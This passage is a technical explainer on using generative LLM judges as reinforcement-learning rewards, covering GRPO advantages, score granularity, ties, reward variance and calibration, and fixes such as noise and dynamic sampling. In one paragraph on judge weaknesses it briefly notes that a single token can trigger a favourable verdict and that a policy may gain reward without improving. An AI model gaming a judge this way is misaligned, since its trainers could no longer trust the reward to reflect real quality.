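# Generative judges as reinforcement learning rewards: score granularity and calibration

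## How a judge's verdict becomes a reward

A generative judge is a language model that reads a prompt and one or more answers, usually writes out some reasoning, and ends with a written verdict such as "8", "Yes" or "A is better". Developers use such judges in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model produces answers, receives a number called a reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of answer that received higher rewards. A simple program can supply the reward for a mathematics problem with a known result, or for code with unit tests. No such program exists for an essay or a research report, so the reward has to come from another model, or from the same model acting as the judge.

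For years, the reward usually came from a scalar reward model, a network that outputs a single real number. A judge outputs a word or a digit, so someone has to decide how to convert it into a numerical reward. This choice matters because the training algorithm uses small differences between rewards, which a verdict records only coarsely.

### One prompt through a training step

The model being trained is called the policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes a typical small setup. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the training data were 5,584 mathematics problems. At each step, the program drew 32 problems and the policy wrote eight answers to each, sampled with enough randomness that the answers differed. Each answer is called a rollout, and the eight rollouts for the same problem form a group. Each step needed 256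 rewards, so the 100-step run needed 25,600, and a judge that wrote a critique of every answer would have had to write that many critiques.

Each reward applies to a complete answer and doesn't indicate which of its sentences were good. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formalizes this by giving every token of the answer a reward of zero except the last, which earns $R(x,y)$, the score of the whole answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The policy's objective is then the expected value of $R(x,y)$.

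The raw reward does not enter the update directly. A reward of 7 is good news on a prompt where the other rollouts earned 5 and bad news where they earned 9, so the algorithm first converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better the rollout did than a baseline. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains an additional network to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes the mean of the group instead. As Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, write it, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

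$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ the mean reward of the group and $s_r$ the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a judge with a scale from 0 to 10 gives the eight rollouts 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7 and 6. The mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation 0.87. The rollout with a 9 gets an advantage of +1.73, the three with an 8 get +0.58, the three with a 7 get −0.58, and the last gets −1.73. The update then raises the probability of every token in the rollouts with positive advantages and lowers it in the others, in proportion to the advantage. Leaving out the terms that keep each step small, the gradient is

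$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)$$

with $m$ the group size, $o_i$ the rollout and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$. Had all eight rollouts received the same score, every advantage would have been zero and the prompt would have contributed nothing to this sum.

Adding a constant to all eight rewards doesn't change the advantages, because the mean rises by the same amount. A judge that is uniformly generous on a prompt therefore does no harm there. Multiplying all eight by a positive constant also changes nothing, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor. The drawback is that a group whose scores run from 7.9 to 8.1 produces advantages as large as a group whose scores run from 2 to 10, if the scores are spaced in the same proportions. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a variant called Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the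 standard deviation. The advantage is then $r_i - \bar r$, so a small spread in the rewards gives a small update.

### The scalar reward model

A scalar reward model starts from a pretrained language model. Its designers remove the part that predicts the next token and put in its place a linear layer, which maps the network's final internal representation of the prompt and answer to one number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which takes the probability that answer $y_a$ beats answer $y_b$ to be a function of the difference between their scores:

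$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_a) - r_\phi(x,y_b)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_a$ is the preferred answer, $r_\phi$ is the reward model with parameters $\phi$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

The difference inside the brackets is the margin, which under this loss is measured in log-odds. A margin of 0 corresponds to even odds, and a margin of 1 to a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer. If annotators chose one answer over another 73 times in 100, the loss is lowest when the margin between the two is 1. The margin from a well-trained scalar model therefore shows both which answer people prefer and how large a share of them prefer it.

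The scores themselves have no such meaning. Adding any quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to $r_\phi(x,y)$ leaves the loss unchanged, because $c(x)$ appears in both terms of the difference and cancels. The data therefore cannot determine $c(x)$, and scores of 3.1 on one prompt and 1.4 on another do not show that the first answer was better. Agnihotri and Kapoor list this lack of comparability across prompts among the weaknesses of these models. GRPO is unaffected because subtracting the group mean also removes $c(x)$.

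The output is continuous because a linear layer applied to a vector of real numbers can return practically any real number. Two different answers therefore almost never receive the same score. This gives GRPO a difference to learn from almost always, but a difference in the third decimal place may not reflect anything in the answers that a reader would care about.

### The generative judge

A generative judge keeps the part of the network that predicts tokens. It takes instructions, the prompt and the material to be graded as input, and outputs a critique followed by a verdict token, the digit or word that expresses the judgement. A short program then extracts that token.

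In pointwise judging, the model grades one answer at a time. Many developers have it give a number, while others split the task into criteria. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the baseline judge, Qwen3-8B, wrote a separate judgement for each item on a list of requirements. A program parsed each judgement into Yes or No, and the reward combined the results using each item's weight. In pairwise judging, the model reads two answers together and picks the better one. The judge in *Teach-to-Reason* (2026) compared two chains of reasoning about a chest X-ray and had to return exactly A or B, with no ties. The program randomly assigned the texts to the two positions because judges tend to favour one position regardless of the text in it. A judge prompt in *ArenaFlow* (2026) combines scoring and comparison. The judge must score each of two answers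 from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth and clarity, then name a winner, which may be "Tie".

The extraction step can introduce errors of its own. For its yes/no tasks, *Teach-to-Reason* handled malformed output by searching the text for a "no" between tags and recording "yes" if it found none, so a garbled judgement counted in the answer's favour by default.

Developers often take an existing model and only write instructions for it, but they can also train a judge. For the pairwise case Wang and colleagues give the loss as

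$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\phi(w = l \mid s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the string of instructions, prompt and both answers, $w$ is the verdict token and $l$ is the letter of the answer that people preferred. This is the cross-entropy loss that trains any language model to predict its next token, applied to one token. If people preferred A and the judge gave "A" a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36; at 0.99 it is 0.01. In versions with a critique, the judge learns to write its analysis first and the verdict after it.

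Both losses penalise a low probability for the preferred answer, but the models compute that probability differently. The Bradley-Terry model scores each answer separately and derives the probability from the difference between the scores, so after training it can score any single answer. A pairwise judge computes the probability from both texts together, without producing a score for either one. Its preferences may not even fit a common scale, since it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

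### Two answers, graded four ways

This example uses two correct answers to the prompt "Why does the sky look blue?" Answer 1 explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths of sunlight more strongly than long ones. Answer 2 also explains why the sky does not look violet, even though violet light has a shorter wavelength than blue. The numbers below are invented, but each row has the form that its grader returns.

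| Grader | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Information for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 1.37 | 1.92 | Answer 2 ahead by 0.55 |
| Pointwise judge, scale 0 to 10 | critique, then "8" | critique, then "8" | a tie |
| Pointwise judge, three criteria with weights 3, 3 and 1 | Yes, Yes, No: 6 | Yes, Yes, Yes: 7 | Answer 2 ahead by 1 |
| Pairwise judge | one critique of both answers | "Answer 2 is better" | Answer 2 ahead, by an unknown amount |

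The scalar model's margin of 0.55 corresponds to a 63% chance that people prefer Answer 2. The pointwise judge may well have mentioned the remark about violet light in its critique, but both answers fit the description of an 8, so the program loses the distinction when it keeps only the digit. The list of criteria preserves the distinction because its writer thought to include the point about violet light. The pairwise verdict correctly favors Answer 2 but doesn't indicate by how much.

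Wang and colleagues propose that a reward should have two properties. Order preservation means that the better of two answers to the same prompt gets the higher reward, and margin awareness means that the difference in reward is proportional to the difference in quality. The scalar model's reward is designed to have both properties, but the pairwise verdict can only preserve order. To get a reward for each of eight rollouts from pairwise verdicts, a developer also has to use something like the probability of the verdict token or the number of wins against the other rollouts.

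### Why developers use judges all the same

Scalar models supply margins directly, but Wang and colleagues attribute the appeal of judges to abilities that scalar models leave unused. A language model can follow written instructions, reason step by step before giving a verdict, and often improve a judgement by spending more computation on it. A scalar model does none of this because it reads the answer and returns a number at once. Instructions also make a judge easier to redirect. To reward brevity, a developer can add a line to the judge's prompt, whereas a scalar model would need new preference data.

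There is evidence that this makes judges better at ranking. Wang and colleagues trained one model of each kind from the same base, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the same preference data, which included rationales written by human annotators. The judge ranked answers much more accurately than the other model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two collections of answer pairs with a known better answer. Most of this lead disappeared when they used each model as the reward in reinforcement learning, with the probability of the judge's verdict token as its score. They attribute the loss to this way of turning a verdict into a score. After a written critique, the verdict token's probability tends to move close to 0 or 1, and even when it doesn't, it reflects the judge's confidence rather than the size of the quality gap between the answers.

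The paper calls this experiment preliminary. It used one small base model, and it motivates the paper's own method, which builds rewards from rankings. Another possible explanation is that ranking accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to training. Agnihotri and Kapoor cite earlier work in which scores on reward benchmarks predicted the results of reinforcement learning poorly. Judges also don't always rank better than scalar models. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's test on answers with known correctness, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters placed a right answer above a wrong one with a probability of 0.708, and a judge with 27 billion parameters did so with a probability of 0.709. However, that judge gave its verdict without a critique, so it lacked the reasoning that is supposed to be its advantage.

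Another drawback of judges is the compute they need. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that the strongest judges write long critiques and often sample several of them, so judging takes up a large share of the compute in each training step. They also list known weaknesses of judges, including overconfidence, sensitivity to the order of the options, and susceptibility to single tokens that trigger a favourable verdict. Scalar models have comparable defects, such as a bias towards long answers, and with either kind the policy may learn to gain reward without improving.

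Some large developers have nevertheless moved to judges. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that grades its own answers to open-ended questions by voting over several judgements. On RewardBench, another collection of answer pairs, a single judgement by DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0 on average and a majority of six scored 89.6, so some of its errors varied enough between judgements for a vote to remove them. For tasks without a simple check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces scalar reward models entirely with a judge guided by rubrics, which are written grading criteria. The policy itself is the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles together. The report credits this design with "highly robust scoring" and a small need for human annotation, but gives no figures to support the claim. Because the same model writes and grades, a blind spot in the model may affect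 both its answers and its grading.

Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI, likewise grades its own answers by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. During training, its developers keep updating the judge with results from problems that have checkable solutions, so the grading doesn't rest entirely on the model's own opinion. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced K2's successor, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the newer model's judge writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. They also say that none of the reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 states whether the judge's scores are calibrated, and that the Kimi K2 report lists a finer treatment of calibrated uncertainty as future work. Agnihotri and Kapoor are promoting a competing reward built by their own company, but the gap they describe is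 real. The reports show that judges are in use at the largest scale, but not how good their scores are.

### Distinct values, noise and meaning

The quality of the reward depends partly on its granularity, the number of distinct values it takes in practice. A judge told to score on a wide scale may still use only a few of its values. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two judges score, rank and compare the same text descriptions and checked the results against the reward built into the task. The stronger judge was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the weaker one at ranking but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring. Its scores were clustered at two values, with 274 descriptions at 0 and 731 at 9, so about half of the pairs it should have told apart were tied. Only 2.7% were tied in its rankings, so the judge could evidently draw distinctions that its scores did not show.

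Scores are also noisy. Judges usually sample their text with some randomness (*Teach-to-Reason* used a moderate temperature of 0.7), so the same answer may earn a 9 one time and an 8 the next. A change in one score also affects the advantages of the other rollouts in the group. If the best of the eight rollouts in the earlier example had received an 8 instead of a 9, its advantage would have fallen from 1.73 to 0.90, and the advantages of the three other rollouts with an 8 would have risen from 0.58 to 0.90, although nothing about those rollouts had changed. More decimal places do not reduce this noise. A judge that appended random decimals to its scores would have no ties, but the added differences would not reflect the quality of the answers.

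A reward of 0.8, read as a probability, is calibrated if about 80% of the answers that receive it are correct. A calibrated reward can still be useless. If half of all answers are correct and a judge gives every answer 0.5, its calibration is perfect but every advantage is zero. A judge may also rank all eight rollouts correctly while scoring them far too high. This doesn't affect GRPO's advantages if the error is the same for the whole group, but an uneven error does. For example, a judge that rates decent answers almost as high as excellent ones shrinks the gap between them relative to the other gaps in the group, and dividing by the standard deviation cannot restore it.

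## What ties and coarse scales do to the advantage

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all receive the same score. How often this happens depends more on how the judge's ratings are distributed across the scale than on how many levels the judge's instructions include.

### How often a whole group ties

Let $p_k$ be the probability that a new rollout for a given prompt receives rating $k$. It combines the randomness of the policy, which writes a different answer each time, with the randomness of the judge. If the $G$ rollouts in a group are independent, all of them receive rating $k$ with probability $p_k^G$. A group cannot tie at two levels at once, so the probabilities add up:

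$$P(\text{whole group tied}) = \sum_k p_k^G$$

Suppose a judge gives the answers to some prompt a 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The probability that all eight rollouts in a group get the same score is $0.2^8 + 0.7^8 + 0.1^8 \approx 0.058$, so about 6% of groups tie. Almost all of these ties are at 8. If the judge gives 90% of the answers an 8, the share of tied groups rises to $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$.

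| Probabilities of 7, 8 and 9 | 2 rollouts tie | 4 tie | 8 tie | 16 tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 33% | 4% | 0.05% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 54% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 82% | 66% | 43% | 19% |

The rollouts in a larger group are less likely to all get the same score, but the chance that any two given rollouts tie doesn't depend on group size. In the middle row, a group of eight nearly always contains at least two different scores, yet more than half of its pairs are tied, and GRPO gives both rollouts in a tied pair the same advantage.

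Extending the scale from 10 to 100 points changes nothing if the judge still uses the same three values, but splitting the most common score makes complete ties much rarer. If half of the 8s in the middle row became 8.5s, the chance of a complete tie would fall from 6% to 0.05%.

Ratings also cluster more on some prompts than on others, which makes ties more frequent than the average distribution suggests. Suppose the judge gives one level to every answer on half of the prompts, and to 80% of the answers on the other half. The average is still 90%, but 58% of groups tie instead of 43%.

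Tie rates of this size occur in practice with rewards of 0 and 1, where the sum reduces to $p^G + (1-p)^G$ for a success probability $p$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. By this formula, 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect. Drawing groups directly from the recorded answers gave a figure within two percentage points.

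*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that hard prompts contributed to training least often. With eight rollouts per group, easy prompts contributed on an average of 5.26 steps per run, those in a middle category on 3.13, and hard ones on 2.14.

When every answer in a group gets the same score, the GRPO advantage is undefined, because each score's difference from the group mean is zero and so is the standard deviation it is divided by. Implementations either skip the group or add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. Either way, generating and judging the eight answers uses compute, but the rewards contribute no gradient. A separate penalty for drifting away from the starting model may still change the policy.

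### Shifts, scales and tiny gaps

Rescaling the scores is no remedy for ties, since a shift or a positive factor common to the whole group cancels out of GRPO's advantages. If each reward $r_i$ becomes $a r_i + b$ with $a > 0$, the group mean becomes $a\bar r + b$ and the standard deviation $a s_r$, so

$$A_i' = \frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\bar r + b)}{a s_r} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r} = A_i$$

A developer can therefore use a scale of 0 to 10 or 0 to 1 and get the same training run, but only if the shift and the factor apply to the whole reward. If the reward adds the judge's score to another term, such as a correctness test, multiplying the judge's score alone changes its weight in the sum.

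The drawback of this invariance is clearest in a group with seven 8s and one 9. The mean is 8.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the 9 gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331 = 2.65$ and each 8 gets −0.38. If the 9 is replaced with 8.01, its deviation from the mean shrinks to 0.00875 and the standard deviation to 0.00331, so the advantage is still 2.65. One higher score in an otherwise tied group of $G$ always gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is the largest that any rollout in the group can have.

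With whole-number ratings, the smallest possible gap is a full point, which may well reflect a real difference. A finer scale removes ties but allows gaps of a hundredth of a point, which GRPO amplifies to the same size as a full-point gap. If the two answers are equally good, the judge is oversensitive, meaning that it rewards equal answers differently, and the policy takes a full-sized step towards an arbitrary one. The small constant in the denominator helps only if it is of the same order as the standard deviation. In this example, a constant of 0.0033 would halve the advantage, while 0.000001 would leave it almost unchanged.

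### Leaving out the division

Dr. GRPO, the variant that uses $r_i - \bar r$ as the advantage, preserves the size of the gap between scores. The single 9 among 8s now gets an advantage of 0.875, and the single 8.01 gets 0.00875. But the scale matters again, since moving from a scale of 0 to 1 to one of 0 to 10 multiplies every advantage by ten. Prompts on which the judge happens to spread its scores widely also have a larger effect on the policy. All advantages in a tied group are still zero.

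*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed the variant for a different reason. It argued that dividing by the standard deviation weights prompts unequally by difficulty, because rewards vary little on very easy and very hard prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates this with a group split 7–1, where the small standard deviation inflates the advantages, and concludes that GRPO gives the most weight to prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the odd response, whose advantage is 2.65 compared with 1 for a correct answer in a group split 4–4, but not of the group as a whole.

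Bay and Yearick's algebra shows why. For rewards of 0 and 1, the update from a group with $k$ correct rollouts is the average gradient of the correct ones minus the average gradient of the incorrect ones, multiplied by a factor that depends on the split:

$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G} \qquad\qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}$$

A 4–4 split has a factor of 0.50 under GRPO and 0.25 under Dr. GRPO, and a 7–1 split has factors of 0.33 and 0.11. The 7–1 group therefore counts 66% as much as the 4–4 group under GRPO, but only 44% as much under Dr. GRPO. The same algebra applies when a judge uses just two scores within a group, a distance $d$ apart. The Dr. GRPO factor is then multiplied by $d$, while the GRPO factor does not depend on $d$.

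The extra weight can be useful. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of the gradient falling on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single adjustable success probability, GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

Experiments with language models mostly suggest the opposite. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a case study on the arithmetic game Countdown, found that the division generally lowered final performance. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the division. The model trained without it scored 0.06 higher on average on a measure of how faithfully a model expresses its uncertainty.

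With a judge, the choice depends on how much one can trust a small gap in scores. When a program has checked the answers, a lone success on a hard problem is real, and there are good reasons to amplify it. But when a judge gives one answer a 9 and the other seven an 8, it might have given that answer an 8 too on another reading.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

A reward can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this problem through the variance of the reward over the answers that the policy is likely to write. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reward $r$, it equals

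$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent answers. A tied pair adds nothing to this average, and a wide gap adds a lot. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of answer pairs that the reward puts in the right order, however close together it puts them.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the time training needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting $V$ to an eighth therefore doubles the bound. The same bound applies to the time needed to raise the true quality that the reward stands for.

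The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks with the variance when a model chooses its tokens through a softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. A small gradient could still grow after a few steps and allow a fast run, so Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too. The policy therefore stays in a nearly flat region for a long time.

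The theorem assumes infinitely small steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few rollouts. The theorem also assumes that the objective is the plain average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. GRPO's division changes that objective, so the bound applies more directly to Dr. GRPO.

The paper's other results need a stronger simplification, that the policy has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. Under that assumption, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while an almost entirely inaccurate one can improve it quickly. The accurate reward in the proof ranks all answers correctly but gives nearly the same reward to every answer the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one gives a much higher reward to one good answer and may rank all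 the others wrongly. Training soon leads the policy to that answer, provided the policy has a reasonable chance of writing it at the start.

To test this on real models, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true measure of quality. They trained five other reward models on preferences labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy. They also built a compressed version of ArmoRM, which ranks answers the same way but gives them scores that are closer together. They then put all the rewards on a common scale and measured each on answers from the initial policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

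| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 |
| Trained on none of the policy's own pairs | 0.314 | 0.587 |
| ArmoRM, the true measure | 0.256 | 1.000 |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 1.000 |

The policy trained on compressed ArmoRM improved in true quality much more slowly than those trained on the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the data), one of the trained models beat ArmoRM itself as a reward. Across the rewards, the gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.834 with variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both the policy's answers and others, had the highest correlation, at 0.940.

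The negative correlation is partly due to the design, since the set is small and includes a model built to be accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always negatively related to improvement. High variance doesn't guarantee better true quality. In a comparison of four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own reward the most, but it was inaccurate and true quality did not rise with the reward. Accuracy also matters more in long runs, because a policy trained on an inaccurate reward stops improving sooner and may then get worse.

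The experiments used RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group and does not divide the difference by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that RLOO's advantages equal those of Dr. GRPO up to a constant factor, which is 8/7 for groups of eight. Razin and colleagues repeated part of the work with GRPO in an appendix.

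These results concern how spread out a judge's scores are, and a fine scale doesn't guarantee a wide spread. The judge that gives 7, 8 and 9 with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.29, and the one that gives 90% of answers an 8, with the rest split evenly between 7 and 9, has a variance of 0.10. A judge that scored in hundredths but placed everything between 7.9 and 8.1 would have a variance of at most 0.01. A yes/no verdict that splits the answers evenly has the largest variance possible on its scale.

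### When the judge gives everyone full marks

In the extreme case, the judge's score is the same for the whole group. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, worked out what happens when such a score is only one part of the reward. They trained a planner, a model that writes reasoning for a second, frozen model called the executor, which then produces the final answer. Each piece of reasoning earned

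$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s\,u$$

where $V$ is 1 if the final answer passes a check and 0 otherwise, $s$ is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning, and $u$ is an estimate of how much the reasoning raises the executor's success rate.

Suppose that $s$ equals some constant $c$ for every rollout in the group. Let $q$ be the executor's success probability with the reasoning and $q_0$ its success probability without any. The expected value of $V$ is $q$ and that of $u$ is $q - q_0$, so

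$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)\,q - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,q_0$$

The last term is the same for all rollouts on a prompt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. The factor $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)$ is positive and cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This leaves only the ranking by $q$, as though there were no judge. Under Dr. GRPO, the factor would remain and change the size of the step, but the judge would still add no information about which reasoning is better.

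Han and colleagues came close to this case when they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to score the reasoning against a written rubric. Of 600 logged scores, 573 were exactly 1.0. If these scores were independent, 69% of groups of eight would have contained only scores of 1.0. The share would be higher if the 27 lower scores came from only a few prompts.

On four code benchmarks, the planner solved 51.55% of the problems when trained with this prompted judge and 54.89% when trained with a reward model that had learned to tell good reasoning from versions with deliberately inserted errors. It solved 52.28% with the correctness check as the only reward, and 50.49% before any training.

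The lemma explains why the judge didn't help, but not why training with it produced a worse result than training without it. Even with $s$ stuck at 1, the reward contained $u$, which averages several runs of the executor and should have been less noisy than a single check. Han and colleagues suspect noise in the judge's scores, but the 0.73-point difference may also be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of ties, because training also gave the model thousands of examples of the errors it was meant to find.

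This judge was small and had no training for the task, but the stronger judge in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* also bunched its scores. Training can counter this bunching. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that reads one answer, reasons about it, and gives it a score between 0 and 10, with decimals allowed. They had no ratings to train it on, only 22,000 synthetic pairs in which one answer was known to be better, so they had the judge score the two answers separately and rewarded it when the scores matched the known order.

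A tie does not agree with that order, so training discourages ties. But a lead of 0.1 earns the same reward as a lead of 5, so the judge learns to separate answers without learning how far apart to score them. A judge trained this way may produce fewer ties and more of the small gaps that GRPO amplifies.

### Breaking ties with noise

A developer can also adjust the judge's scores without changing the judge. The simplest way is to add a small random number to each reward before computing the advantages. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) drew this number either from a normal distribution or uniformly from −0.05 to 0.05, with the same standard deviation of about 0.03. Its rewards came from fixed rules, such as checking whether the final answer was correct.

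They report better results on three sets of math problems. The figures below are test accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, except on Geometry3K, which contains diagrams and so uses the model's vision version.

| | GSM8K | MATH | Geometry3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.91 | 39.00 | 40.43 |
| GRPO | 89.07 | 48.01 | 43.10 |
| GRPO with normal noise | 90.76 | 52.55 | 44.67 |

Training with noise for 1,000 steps gave better results than plain GRPO reached in 9,000. Noise also raised Dr. GRPO's GSM8K score from 86.13 to 87.69. A noise range of ±0.01 had little effect, and ±0.5 obscured the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the rules with a reward model that returns a continuous score between 0 and 1, adding noise made no visible difference to speed or accuracy, so the method seems to depend on the reward being discrete.

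Reward noise matters most in tied groups. In a group with one correct answer and seven wrong ones, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.33, so noise of 0.03 changes an advantage by only about 0.09. In a tied group, noise is the only source of variation, and GRPO scales it up to the size of an ordinary advantage when it divides by the standard deviation. The policy then takes a step as large as any other in a random direction. These steps cancel out on average, because the noise is as likely to raise a rollout's reward as to lower it.

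Wei and colleagues explain the benefit with the theorem of Razin and colleagues, arguing that noise adds to the variance of the reward and so reduces the lower bound on training time. This argument is weak because the variance in the theorem measures how much the reward differs between answers, and new noise with a mean of zero doesn't change any answer's average reward. Wei and colleagues themselves prove that the expected gradient stays the same, so with the exact gradients that the theorem assumes, training would run identically with and without noise.

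Their other suggestion, that random steps help the policy explore, fits the results better, but it also raises the worry that any random update might have helped. Earlier work had found that even random rewards improve Qwen models, so they also tested the method on Llama and Mistral models and saw gains there.

The evidence applies only partly to judges. When a rule gives eight answers a 1, they are equally correct, and a random preference among them does little harm. Eight answers that a judge scores 8 may differ in quality, and the noise ranks the worse of two such answers higher half the time. Wei and colleagues also show that noise makes the ranking of answers less accurate overall. With whole-number ratings and a range of ±0.05, the noise can't reverse a one-point lead, so it harms only the ranking of tied answers.

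### Dropping the tied groups

The other common fix is to discard tied groups and draw new ones, which *DAPO* (2025) calls dynamic sampling. The program keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups that each contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Without this filter, the number of useful prompts per batch shrinks as the policy improves, and the gradient becomes noisier. The policy reached the same performance in fewer steps when the filter was used. For a judge, the equivalent condition is that the standard deviation of the group's scores is above zero.

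If a share $T$ of groups ties, filling one place in the batch takes $1/(1-T)$ groups on average. At 6%, few extra groups are needed. At 43%, a batch of 32 prompts requires about 56 groups, so the policy writes some 450 answers instead of 256. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training much, because the longest answers in a batch usually determine how long generation takes. That argument is weaker when a judge assigns the rewards, since it must grade every group before the program can tell whether to keep it. In this example, the judge would write nearly 200 critiques per step for groups that the program discards.

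The performance gain is also uncertain. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that accuracy peaked at around step 75 and that the filter limited further improvement compared with training without it. The paper suggests that the filter can remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only poor ones. This explanation is less trustworthy than the observation, because *DAPO*'s rule discards whole groups and keeps only those with both correct and incorrect answers. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, added noise clearly outperformed the filter.

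Filtering also shifts training towards some prompts and distorts the baseline on those that remain. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, rollouts on the hardest and easiest prompts nearly always tie, so training concentrates on a narrow band of medium-difficulty prompts. It gives harder prompts more rollouts instead of fixing the group size. Bay and Yearick calculate that obtaining 95% of the average update that an unlimited group would give takes 11 rollouts for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 69 for one with a 5% success rate.

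Filtering out tied groups distorts the baseline. Suppose that 90% of the answers to a prompt earn an 8 and the rest a 7. The true average is 7.9, so an 8 is 0.1 better than expected. The filter removes the groups made up entirely of 8s, and in the remaining groups an 8 beats the group mean by 0.17 on average. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of error without removing it.

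In mathematics, a group of all-correct answers usually comes from a problem the policy has mastered, so dropping it loses little. The filter also drops a group in which a judge gives all eight responses an 8, but that group may come from a prompt on which the policy still has much to learn and the judge's scale is too coarse to show it.

Neither repair identifies which of two tied answers is better. If both explanations of the blue sky receive an 8, noise ranks the one that mentions violet light higher half the time. The filter drops both if the other six rollouts also got an 8, and otherwise keeps them with identical advantages. Because the scores are identical, any method that uses only the scores cannot do better than chance. The judge's token probabilities may still reflect some of the difference, for example if it gave the token "9" a probability of 0.4 for one answer and 0.1 for the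 other before writing "8" for both.

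## Reading a continuous score from token probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program that records only the digit the model writes as its rating discards these probabilities. The expected score, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, keeps some of this information. It requires no training and almost no extra compute.

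### From the verdict token to the expected score

The developer first writes the judge's instructions so that the verdict is one token from a short list and always comes at the same place, such as directly after "Score:". The program runs the judge up to that place and reads the logits of the listed tokens, the raw numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities. It then applies the softmax to those tokens alone and takes the average:

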